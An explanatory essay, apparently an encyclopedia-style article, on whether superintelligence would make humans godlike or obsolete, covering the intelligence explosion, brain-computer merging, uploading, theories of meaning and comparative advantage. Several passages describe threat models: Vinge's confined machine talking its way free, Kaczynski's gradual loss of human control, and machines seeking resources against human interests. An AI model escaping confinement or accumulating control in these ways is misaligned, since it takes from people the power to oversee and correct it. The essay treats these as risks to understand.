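# Would a superintelligence make humans godlike or obsolete, and what would become of human purpose?

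## Superintelligence, purpose and where the question came from

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that would far outperform the best humans in virtually every field. Some people who expect one to arrive think it would cure diseases, end poverty and carry out almost any wish, giving ordinary people powers that myths reserved for gods. Others think it would leave people with no work that anyone would pay for and no say over events, or would kill them. Both views raise the question of what reason people would have to do anything once machines did everything better.

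The word "superintelligence" owes much of its present meaning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined it as an intellect that is far ahead of even the cleverest people in almost every field, and he counted creative science, wisdom and skill in dealing with others among those fields. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, and neither would a machine that did superb physics but could not tell when someone was lying to it. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), a mailing-list post, says a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry, and leaves open whether it would be conscious. So a superintelligence could in principle be a person, and much of the talk about godlike humans starts from that possibility.

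In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This comparison assumes that mice, people and machines can all be placed on a single scale of intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that someone might reject such a scale.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might overtake people quickly is older than the word. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, a passage that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, puts near the start of his timeline of such arguments. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, most famously in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs in four steps:

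1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The third step relies on people having built the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine is roughly the best that people can design. Because it is better at design than people are, it can produce something better than itself, which starts the sequence.

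Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before that condition, but *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes it. The condition is important because a machine that isn't docile may also be the last human invention, by leaving people unable to make another. Good was not a pessimist, though, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

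Good also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It is easy to see how it might not. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 25 rounds the latest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the first. Now suppose that each improvement is harder to find than the one before, so that the gains run 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, halving each time. The machines go on improving for ever and never get more than about 21 percent beyond the starting point. Both sequences fit the letter of Good's steps, and only one of them is an explosion. (The numbers are purely for illustration. Nobody knows which sequence real machine design would follow.)

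Chalmers restated the argument as three premises, so that an opponent has to say which one to deny. The premises are that there will be AI as intelligent as people, that AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon afterwards, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a collective decision not to build the machines. His timescale is deliberately loose, with centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

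Chalmers separates this argument from a second one about speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and machines as clever as their human designers take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which time speed has passed every finite limit. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but he argues that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so even a process that stops early could stop far above the human level.

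Thorstad, who surveys the debate, finds that a nontrivial minority of contemporary AI researchers endorse the hypothesis. But the speed of the change matters less for the human future than one might think. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described a version in which a program rewrites itself into superintelligence within weeks or hours, but added that the change would be pivotal even if it came gradually and in many places at once. A superintelligence is by definition better at inventing than people are, however long it took to arrive.

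### AI in late 2026

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive have a patchy record. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000. Chalmers's list of predictions also includes one for 2021 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later withdrew it. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

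Nobody has publicly shown a system that meets Bostrom's definition, but the machines of autumn 2026 do things that few people expected so soon. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, recounts that on 8 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, reportedly the work of as many as 10,000 AI agents in tandem. Expert expectations had moved before that. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, give 2047 as the median expert date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey of a year earlier had put it thirteen years later. (Language models drafted most of that review and human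 researchers checked it; the 2047 figure dates from 2023, so it predates the systems that Klainerman describes.)

None of this amounts to Good's loop, which Klainerman argues has not begun. He grants that several systems improve themselves in some sense. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, within a learning framework that people had designed and that it could not alter. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further by modifying the software of its own coding agent and testing the changes on programming problems, so it can get better at making the next change. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some that engineers use to train its underlying language model. Klainerman considers these systems components of a self-sustaining process, which would need only computing resources, power and data, with no person stepping in to redesign it. He compares building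 such a process to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Seventy years of work on that problem, he notes, have produced many of the parts but no cell, because processes that succeed separately can disable one another when combined.

The comparison is a useful warning against adding up partial successes, but it sets a very high bar. A research programme in which machines did nine tenths of the work would fail Klainerman's test, yet it might still advance too fast for anyone to follow. His other main objection is that today's systems pursue objectives that people supply, while the great changes in science came from new concepts. He asks what quantity a machine would have had to minimise to discover general relativity. The question is a good one, but natural selection optimised only for reproduction and still produced brains that discovered general relativity. The objection also does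 not affect Good's reasoning from the second step onward, because an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better than people at inventing concepts too. Klainerman doubts that present methods lead to such a machine.

Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research would settle more than analogies can. Sarma and colleagues call this speedup the leading indicator of rapid gains, and they suggest that forecasters who think human-level AI is still a long way off should revise their assumptions if machines automate more than half of that research. They add that the leading laboratories are best placed to track the speedup but may be reluctant to share what they find. Klainerman's argument does not depend on any estimate of it.

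### Surpassed or amplified

Good had already seen that the explosion could end in opposite ways. In his lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he said that once machines took over all the problems of science and technology, nobody would need to work, and the result would be either "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Researchers now call this alignment, which means that a system pursues what the people it serves want or value.

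Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics in San Diego and wrote science fiction, thought that Good had stopped short of the disturbing part. Such a machine would no more be humanity's tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He considered two ways of keeping it obedient and rejected both. The first was to confine it, but he argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over years of his own time, surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set him free. The second was to build rules into its mind, but rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. The second argument seems stronger, since it depends on how companies and armies behave, which we know something about.

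Vinge's essay is the natural origin of the present question because it also describes a second route to superintelligence, which he called Intelligence Amplification. Instead of building a mind from nothing, engineers would extend human minds through better networks, teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, and eventually direct links to the brain. He expected this to be easier than AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the essay he no longer thought so. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", a worry that the historian Yuval Noah Harari later popularized. Vinge added that a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one, which would still carry the effects of millions of years of deadly competition.

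In his best case, humans become their own successors by growing into the superhuman minds themselves. Those who prefer to stay as they are would be treated kindly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", though someone else would be in charge. Elsewhere in the essay he imagines a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. He admits that one of his own wishes might be to become such a being.

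Seven years later Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the same contrast to a much larger audience. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) begins with his chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to gain near immortality by merging with their machines. Joy then read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to displace humans much as northern mammals displaced South America's marsupials after a land bridge rose. In Moravec's account, this happens without violence. Robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space, which drives prices up until people can no longer afford to live. Taxes on the robots might delay this, perhaps for a long time.

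Joy rejected both futures, including the hopeful one in which people download themselves into machines. He asked what the chances were that they would still be themselves, or even human. He proposed that humanity give up certain lines of research, and he pointed to the American renunciation of biological weapons as proof that a country can do so. His essay offers little evidence about superintelligence. Much of it concerns engineered germs and self-copying nanomachines, and it takes its estimates of the risk from other people. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, while Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even chance" of survival. The essay's lasting contribution is that it presented the two futures together and asked whether anybody wanted either.

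### Losing control without dying out

The passage that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Joy read it in a book by Kurzweil and learned who wrote it only when he turned the page. He calls Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but finds some merit in the reasoning, which does not depend on its author's character.

In this scenario, machines make better decisions than people do, so people hand decisions over one at a time, each time for sensible reasons. The systems that keep society running grow too complex for any human being to manage. By then everyone depends on the machines, so switching them off would amount to suicide. The machines are in effective control, although nobody has surrendered power and no machine has seized it. Everybody may be alive, well fed and comfortable.

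That is disempowerment, in which humanity loses the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people stay alive and comfortable. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as the most fundamental fear about AI, that it may end the era of human control on Earth. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The two overlap but are not the same. If people lost control for a generation and then recovered it, that would be disempowerment but not an existential catastrophe. Kaczynski's drift could be both if people never regained control and the machines steered towards something far worse than people might have achieved. Thoughtful people disagree about whether permanent loss of control would still be a catastrophe if the machines steered well.

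In Kaczynski's second case, a small human elite keeps control of the machines and everyone else loses it. If the elite were soft-hearted, it would make sure that everyone else had their physical needs met and a wholesome hobby. He thought their lives would be so purposeless that someone would have to engineer the need for purpose out of them. That prediction depends on whether his idea of purpose is right.

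### Purpose and meaning

A purpose here means an end that gives a person reason to act and that the person's own action helps to bring about. A doctor in a small town, for example, has patients who need her, enjoys her work, and makes people healthier by doing it. She studies a scan to find a tumour, and finds the tumour so that she can remove it. These steps are means to keeping the patient alive. She would think it strange if someone asked what the patient's living was for, because to her it is an end.

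Some of her purposes come from other people. The hospital hired her to run the clinic, and a religious patient might say that God made her to heal. She chose others herself. At nineteen, she picked medicine over law because she wanted people in her town to stop dying young. The given and chosen purposes fit together so well that she may never have told them apart. If the hospital closes the clinic, she loses the purpose the hospital gave her but keeps the one she chose. If instead a machine cures everybody in town, she gets what she always wanted. She still cares about it, but it is no longer her purpose by the definition above, because her own action no longer helps to bring it about.

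Meaning is what makes a life worth caring about beyond its pleasures, and purpose is one of several sources of it. Philosophers disagree about where meaning comes from.

On a subjective theory, the doctor's life has meaning because she cares about what she does and finds it fulfilling, and nothing else is required. If all her remedies were useless and she never learned of it, her life would have been just as meaningful. Many people find this hard to accept, but the theory does explain why a gifted surgeon who feels nothing for the work can say without being mistaken that her life seems empty.

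On an objective theory, healing people adds meaning to a life whether or not the healer enjoys it. Thaddeus Metz defends such a theory in his 2013 book *Meaning in Life*. He argues, roughly, that a life gains meaning when a person uses reason in ways that bear well on the fundamental conditions of human existence, as people do in moral achievement, discovery and art. The doctor's life gains meaning from helping her patients, and would gain more if she worked out why the disease runs in certain families. The bored surgeon's life also has a good deal of meaning, whatever she says about it, and critics of objective theories object to this conclusion.

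Susan Wolf's hybrid theory requires both. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she holds that meaning comes from loving something worthy of love and engaging with it in a positive way. The doctor as first described meets all her requirements. The bored surgeon does not love the work, and the devoted doctor with the useless remedies loves a project that achieves nothing, so neither meets them all.

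None of these theories, as stated, treats the first fact about the doctor, that her patients need her, as a source of meaning, but it can matter indirectly. Suppose that a machine down the road treats the same illnesses equally well and has room for every patient in town. She still heals the people who come to her, but all of them would have recovered without her. Is her work meaningful because it does good, or only if it does good that would not otherwise have happened? If doing good is enough, the machine takes no meaning from her work as long as patients keep coming. If the good must depend on her, she has lost nearly everything an objective theorist could credit. The same question arises for Wolf's theory, which also requires her work to be worth something. Doctors in her position are rare now, but everybody would be in that position in what Bostrom calls the post-instrumental condition,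 a world where no practical end needs human effort.

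## What it would mean for humans to become godlike

People could gain godlike powers in at least three ways. The small-town doctor mentioned earlier, for example, might want to know why a disease runs in certain families and how to stop it.

With delegated power, the doctor asks a superintelligence, which finds the cause and designs a cure. Her own abilities don't change, and she can use the machine's only as long as it and the company that runs it do as she asks. If the machine stops obeying her, she is an ordinary doctor again, or a worse one if her skills have lapsed, and she shares the world with a superintelligence she no longer commands.

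Enhancement changes the doctor herself. Geneticists, surgeons or engineers improve her brain until she can work out the answer on her own. If the improvement is part of her body, she keeps it whatever the machines do. An implant that gets its answers from a distant data centre still leaves her dependent on the machines, so in this respect it is a form of delegated power.

Uploading means running a working copy of a person's brain as software. A copy that ran a thousand times faster than the original could do a year's work in under nine hours, and it would have no body to grow old. The upload would have these abilities itself, rather than relying on a separate servant that could disobey it. But it would depend completely on whoever controlled its hardware, who could pause, duplicate or delete it.

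### Power through an obedient machine

Technology companies mostly promise delegated power. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg offers everyone a superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps them achieve their goals, "experience any adventure", be a better friend and grow into the person they aspire to be. He expects people to use it mainly through devices such as glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He says unnamed rivals instead want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on "a dole of its output".

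What makes this superintelligence personal is who gives the instructions. Meta would still build the infrastructure and deliver the technology. Zuckerberg grants that superintelligence will raise new safety concerns, and that Meta will have to be careful about what it releases openly, but he does not explain what would keep the machine obedient to its owner. He also leaves out the problem of other people. If two people want the same house, the same job or the same spouse, giving each of them a superintelligence settles nothing. (The gods of Greek myth had this trouble constantly.)

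Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's superintelligence team, worries more about control. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes a system that is subordinate to people, works mostly within particular domains and has restricted autonomy. He expects cheap AI companions for everyone who wants one, medical superintelligence within a few years, and cheap, abundant renewable energy before 2040. His best evidence is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that scored 85 percent on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges, where he says human doctors score about 20 percent at most. Those cases are unusually difficult, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary patients.

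Such a machine is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires excelling in practically every field. The doctor could use it to cure her patients, but not to get whatever she wished for. Suleyman deliberately gives up some of the machine's power to make the rest safer, and he admits that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. Vinge had raised the same problem in 1993. Suleyman proposes that companies and governments coordinate, which he calls an immense challenge.

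He also acknowledges that people would have to control a self-improving system constantly and forever. He writes that nobody he has met, whether developer, safety researcher or policy expert, has a reassuring answer on how to guarantee its safety. Yet he says his own version will deliver the benefits without the uncontrollable risks. At present that is an aim, and he offers no method for achieving it.

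### The argument for merging

If nobody can guarantee that the machines will obey, people might do better to join them. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, argued for this in *The Merge*, a blog post of December 2017. His reasoning is informal, but it comes to something like this:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, someone will build superhuman AI, because scientific advances that physics allows eventually happen.
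2. Humans and such machines would both want to be the dominant species, and only one of them can be.
3. Two species that want the same thing, when only one can have it, will come into conflict.
4. Unaided humans would lose that conflict.
5. If humans and machines formed one team whose members all cared about one another, the conflict would not arise.

So a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Altman never quite states that unaided humans would lose, but his picture of the alternative implies it. Humans would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.)

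Elon Musk's implant company, Neuralink, also aims to raise the bandwidth between people and machines and achieve symbiosis with AI, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026). Kurzweil expects brain-computer interfaces first, then tiny robots in the brain that raise intelligence, and finally full uploading, as *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* advocates a faster fusion of man and machine because people will otherwise struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world, a reason that does not depend on conflict.

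The weakest claim in Altman's argument seems to be that machines would want to dominate. Animals compete for territory because evolution favoured those that did, and a machine need not have any such wish. However, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argue that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a machine with no interest in ruling anyone might still take resources people need and use them for something else. This version of the claim applies only to machines whose goals conflict with human ones.

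But such a machine has no obvious reason to team up with people. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, pointed out in the same month that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. His argument requires machines dangerous enough to make merging necessary and friendly enough to agree to it. An advocate could reply that people should merge early, using machine parts that have no goals of their own, and then hold their own against any independent machines that come later. This is a better argument than Altman's, but it works only if the merged people can keep up with those machines.

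It is also unclear what counts as merging. Altman includes both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". In 2017 he thought the merge had already begun, since phones control what we do and search engines determine what we think, and he said he found the algorithms very hard to resist. If that counts as merging, it isn't giving humans godlike powers.

### Ten bits a second

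People who merge with machines can keep up with a superintelligence only if their biological part does not hold back the rest. Musk has claimed that electrodes in people's heads will hugely increase how fast data flows into and out of their brains, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023). But the limit may be the brain itself rather than the connection. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so ten bits are enough to pick one item out of 1,024.

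Typing gives an idea of how they reach the figure. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so with five characters to a word:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers do not seem to explain the low rate. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor must take in about 65 bits. In one recent world record, the competitor did this in roughly 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second for perception alone. Zheng and Meister's other figures range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as many as 50 for recognising objects, so ten bits a second is only a rough figure.

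The senses take in vastly more than the ten bits a second that a person uses. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has 6 million of them, which comes to 1.6 billion bits a second. Even rounded down to a billion, that is 100 million times what a person uses. Zheng and Meister argue that most of the detail in a glance at a room is an illusion, though many people will feel that they take in far more than ten bits from it. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and as a demonstration they suggest having dinner guests close their eyes and describe the scene they have just been looking at.

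By the typist's arithmetic, a novel of 100,000 words contains about 500,000 bits, so a brain link that carried a billion bits a second would deliver it in half a millisecond. But Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits a second. If that rate limits comprehension and not just the eyes, the person would still need three to five hours to take in the novel. The link also couldn't send out decisions faster than the person made them. Meister's view, in Scientific American, is that Musk could communicate with a computer hooked up to his brain no faster than he could by telephone.

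As the machine part of a merged person speeds up, the human part takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a project takes a merged person 100 hours, half of it human thought and half machine computation. If the computation becomes a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 50 hours. A pure machine that did everything at the higher speed would finish in six minutes. The merged person could catch up only by handing more and more of the thinking to the machine.

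The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected that, as Sotala and Yampolskiy report. He argued that the biological part of such a hybrid would be insignificant and that the whole would barely differ from a pure machine. Kurzweil, though enthusiastic, concedes that connecting brains directly to computers would let people keep up with the machines for only another couple of decades.

The fullest reply is *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* by Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics and so has a commercial interest. Angle is willing to accept that people make choices at 10 to 50 bits a second, but argues that they care about more than choosing. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice takes only one bit. A robot could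 receive that bit and make the throw, but the player would lose the fun of the game. This seems right, and it is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost their sight or movement. But it does not show that merged people could compete, because enjoying the game more does not make anyone choose faster.

Jiang notes that the measurements all come from people using their natural bodies to do fixed tasks, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Nobody yet knows how large that stream might be. But Jiang expects that the user of a device that tapped it would have to confirm which signals were meant, because brains also prepare words that people never say and movements that they cancel at the last moment. There would be more to confirm as the device read more. Jiang is also sceptical about loading skills into the brain. A pianist's brain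 activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, so somebody else's brain could not simply play it back.

Bits are also a poor measure of power, since a general can start a battle with one word. If a machine prepared excellent options, a person could steer a great deal at ten bits a second. But this power would again be delegated, and the person would lose it if the machine stopped obeying. Changing the brain instead of the link is more promising. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider an artificial extension that uses the brain's own basic architecture and gradually integrates with it. It is hard to say whether this would lift the ten-bit limit, since neuroscientists cannot yet explain why the limit exists.

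### Implants and brain maps in late 2026

Today's implants are a long way from any of this. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is quadriplegic, received his implant in January 2024 and learned to control a computer cursor with it. By June 2026 the company had 26 patients, up from 21 in January, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026). Basenor is a vendor's blog and took the number from a post on X, so it is only a rough guide. Seven of the participants are British, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. In that article, the lead surgeon describes the aim as returning autonomy to people with severe paralysis.

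Other companies are at an earlier stage. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* recounts how Paradromics first tested its device in a person during an epilepsy operation. OpenAI led an investment in Altman's own company, Merge Labs, in January 2026. The blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) treats that deal as proof that his prophecy was a sales pitch. The deal does give him a financial reason to favour merging, but he wrote his own blog post eight years earlier, and the investment doesn't make its argument any better or worse.

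Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had controlled a cursor at 4.6 bits a second and later at about 8. The website Live in the Future gives a rate of 40 words a minute for text produced by thought, and 140 as the target of a separate speech study. Using the same conversion as for the typist, those rates are about 3 and 12 bits a second. The device produces text at a third of the speed of a fast typist, and its makers hope to reach the speed of conversation. That would be an enormous gain for somebody who cannot speak, but a healthy person can already talk at that speed.

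More electrodes would not obviously change this. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 of them, and Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second. If each electrode followed one neuron, the implant would pick up about 10,000 bits a second, a thousand times what its owner can express. Engineers want the extra data anyway, and Angle explains why by comparing an implant to a speed camera, which needs a detailed picture to read a number plate only a few characters long.

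Uploading a human is much further off. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. It is among the largest pieces of mammalian brain mapped in such detail.

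Researchers have simulated more neurons than they have mapped. In November 2025 researchers reported running a model of the entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But they built it from data about many mice, so it did not copy any particular mouse's brain or memories. A wiring diagram is also not enough to copy a brain. Biologists have had one for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and they still cannot reproduce all of the worm's behavior.

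Zheng and Meister estimate that a human brain stores at most about 50 terabytes, based on 10¹⁴ connections at 5 bits each. That much data would fit on a few large hard drives, but nobody knows how to read it out of a brain.

### Whether the upload would be the same person

If engineers solved all these problems, would the doctor who uploaded herself become godlike, or would she die and leave behind godlike software that remembered her life?

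Suppose first that surgeons replace one percent of her neurons each month with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. She keeps seeing patients, and no one, including her, notices a difference. After a hundred months all her neurons are artificial, and her mind can move to a faster computer. If she survived the first month, and every later month was just like it, she seems to have survived the whole process. Chalmers discusses a case like this in the same paper as his argument about the intelligence explosion, and says he would be happy to upload if he could do it gradually.

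One objection is that harmless steps can add up to a large change, just as removing one grain at a time eventually leaves no heap of sand. The comparison is imperfect, because the heap loses sand at every step while the doctor loses no function. But she might gradually stop being conscious. If consciousness depends on living cells, hers could fade month by month while the artificial parts kept producing the same cheerful reports, and nobody outside could tell.

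Imagine instead that a scanner reads her brain without harming it and a computer starts running the copy. The copy remembers her childhood and is convinced that it is her, but the doctor is still sitting in the chair. One of them could die tomorrow while the other lived on, so they are two people, and they cannot both be the person who walked in. Most of us would say that she is the woman in the chair, and she would not let the technician kill her just because the copy was running. Yet the copy would have been the same if the scan had destroyed her brain, and it is hard to see how her death could turn a program running elsewhere into her.

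People who feel sure about gradual replacement may feel less sure after combining the cases. If the surgeons keep every neuron they remove and reassemble them all in a new body at the end, there are again two claimants to being the original person. The one with the artificial brain has an unbroken history of seeing patients, while the other has every cell of the original brain.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that somebody carries on one's memories, character and intentions, not whether that person is strictly identical to the original. Two people could both do this even though neither would be identical to the original. On his view, the copy would therefore be about as good as ordinary survival. Others hold that a person is a particular living animal or stream of consciousness, and for them the copy is somebody else, an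 artificial successor with the doctor's memories.

Sotala and Yampolskiy mention these puzzles only in a footnote, because uploads that protected humanity against dangerous AI would be useful even if they were not conscious or not the same people. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the puzzles matter more to someone who hopes to enjoy godlike powers personally, because the upload would have to be conscious and still be that person.

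### Staying human and keeping pace

In their review of possible responses to dangerous AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy list merging with machines as promising in the medium term but leave it off their long-term list. They doubt that enhanced people could keep up with machines indefinitely and are unsure whether those people would still be human in the ways we care about.

Enhancing a person with an extension built like the brain might leave their values roughly as they were, while adding programs very unlike a brain could change those values a good deal. Bostrom has speculated that people might outsource one skill after another to modules that are not conscious, until they no longer experienced anything. If the modules gave a large advantage, those who refused them would lose out.

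The economist Robin Hanson describes a further pressure on uploads. Employers would want copies of good workers, and some uploads would agree to be copied. They would multiply, so after enough rounds most uploads would be the kind that does not mind deletion as long as another copy remains. Sotala has also considered minds linking up as closely as the two halves of a brain, so that few separate people would be left. All this is guesswork. Hanson's process, in particular, requires free competition and cheap copying, and a society of uploads might outlaw either.

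On keeping pace, the review sets two analogies against each other. Yudkowsky points out that it was easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than it would be to upgrade a living bird until it could carry passengers. On the other hand, someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Since 2015 events have mostly favoured the aircraft designers, because companies have built machines with broad abilities while brain emulation is still struggling with worms and flies. (The house copiers can claim something too. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and their makers do not fully understand how they work.)

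Even if uploads came first, they might not stay ahead, because brains, unlike software, were not designed to be easy to modify. Moravec thought that uploads could compete with minds native to computers only by becoming radically unlike humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that machines will probably outperform uploads in every field eventually, but they think that in the meantime a team of uploaded researchers running at high speed could gain much more time to work on AI safety. Such a team would also hold tremendous power, so everyone else would need very good reasons to trust it.

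The philosopher Émile Torres goes further and says that merging is a form of extinction. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres reasons that a superintelligence cannot become a biological human, so humans could only form one team with it by becoming digital, and digital beings would be a different species. As evidence of what Altman really wants, Torres cites a 2016 interview in which Altman said that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading our brains into the cloud, and that he would love it. Two years later, Altman signed up with Nectome, a startup, hoping to have a digital brain after his death.

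Torres is right that if everybody uploaded, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, even if nobody had died. How bad that would be depends on whether uploads are the same people or only copies. If they are the same people, humanity would have changed its bodies, which some would regret and others would celebrate. Otherwise, everyone would have died and been replaced by software. The charge of extinction does not apply to implants, since a woman with electrodes in her brain is as human as a woman with a pacemaker.

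Torres is also not entirely fair to Altman in saying that, on Altman's view, those who refuse to merge will be enslaved and die out. Altman's remark about enslavement concerned a future with no merge, and his post presents humanity's fading away as the outcome to avoid. He also counted friendship with a chatbot as a kind of merge.

Some of Torres's other objections hold no matter how extinction is defined. Software does not age, so a tyrant could torture a digital prisoner for ever. Torres also thinks that most people would not choose to become digital brains, and that the billionaires who controlled the technology would not offer everyone the choice. Even a merge that went as planned could therefore leave out most of humanity.

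## What it would mean for humans to become obsolete

People could become obsolete as workers, as decision-makers or as a species. Economic obsolescence means that people can no longer earn a living by working because machines do the same work for less. People would be obsolete as decision-makers if they lost power, as in Kaczynski's scenario, and as a species if they went extinct.

Each of these can happen without the next. Suppose that machines do all the paid work in the small-town doctor's country, and that every citizen owns an equal share of them. The doctor's labour is obsolete, but she lives on her dividends. She and her neighbours still decide by vote whether the machines should build a hospital or a railway. Now suppose that over several decades the votes become a formality, because nobody understands the proposals and the machines do much the same thing whatever the result. People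 have then lost control of their future, though they still receive their dividends and excellent hospital care, and live to a hundred.

The order can also change. An AI system could kill everybody while most people still had jobs. People could also lose control of events while still earning wages under machine managers, because their labor cost less than robots.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that extinction, permanent disempowerment and the irreversible collapse of civilisation each need their own evidence. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Handing decisions to machines is not permanent disempowerment if people have a realistic way of taking them back. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild.

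### Why trade does not guarantee a living

Economists often answer fears that human labour will become obsolete with the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on how much each gives up to do a task.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* illustrates this with a radiologist. In a similar case with invented numbers, a machine can read 60 scans or counsel 6 frightened patients in an hour, while a doctor can read 4 scans or counsel 2 patients. The machine is better at both jobs, but it could read ten scans in the time it takes to counsel one patient, while the doctor could read only two. Suppose the machine's owner has it read five scans for the doctor in exchange for each patient she counsels. In an hour she counsels two patients and gets ten scans read, when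 she could have read only four herself. The owner gives up five scans per patient instead of ten. Both of them gain as long as machine time is scarce.

The machine's owner will never pay the doctor more than the price of ten scans per patient, because at that price the machine might as well do the counselling. So she can earn at most the price of 20 scans an hour. If a scan sells for $1.50, that is $30. If machines become so cheap that a scan sells for a tenth of a cent, it is two cents. She would still have a comparative advantage in counselling, and both sides would still gain from the trade, but she couldn't live on her earnings.

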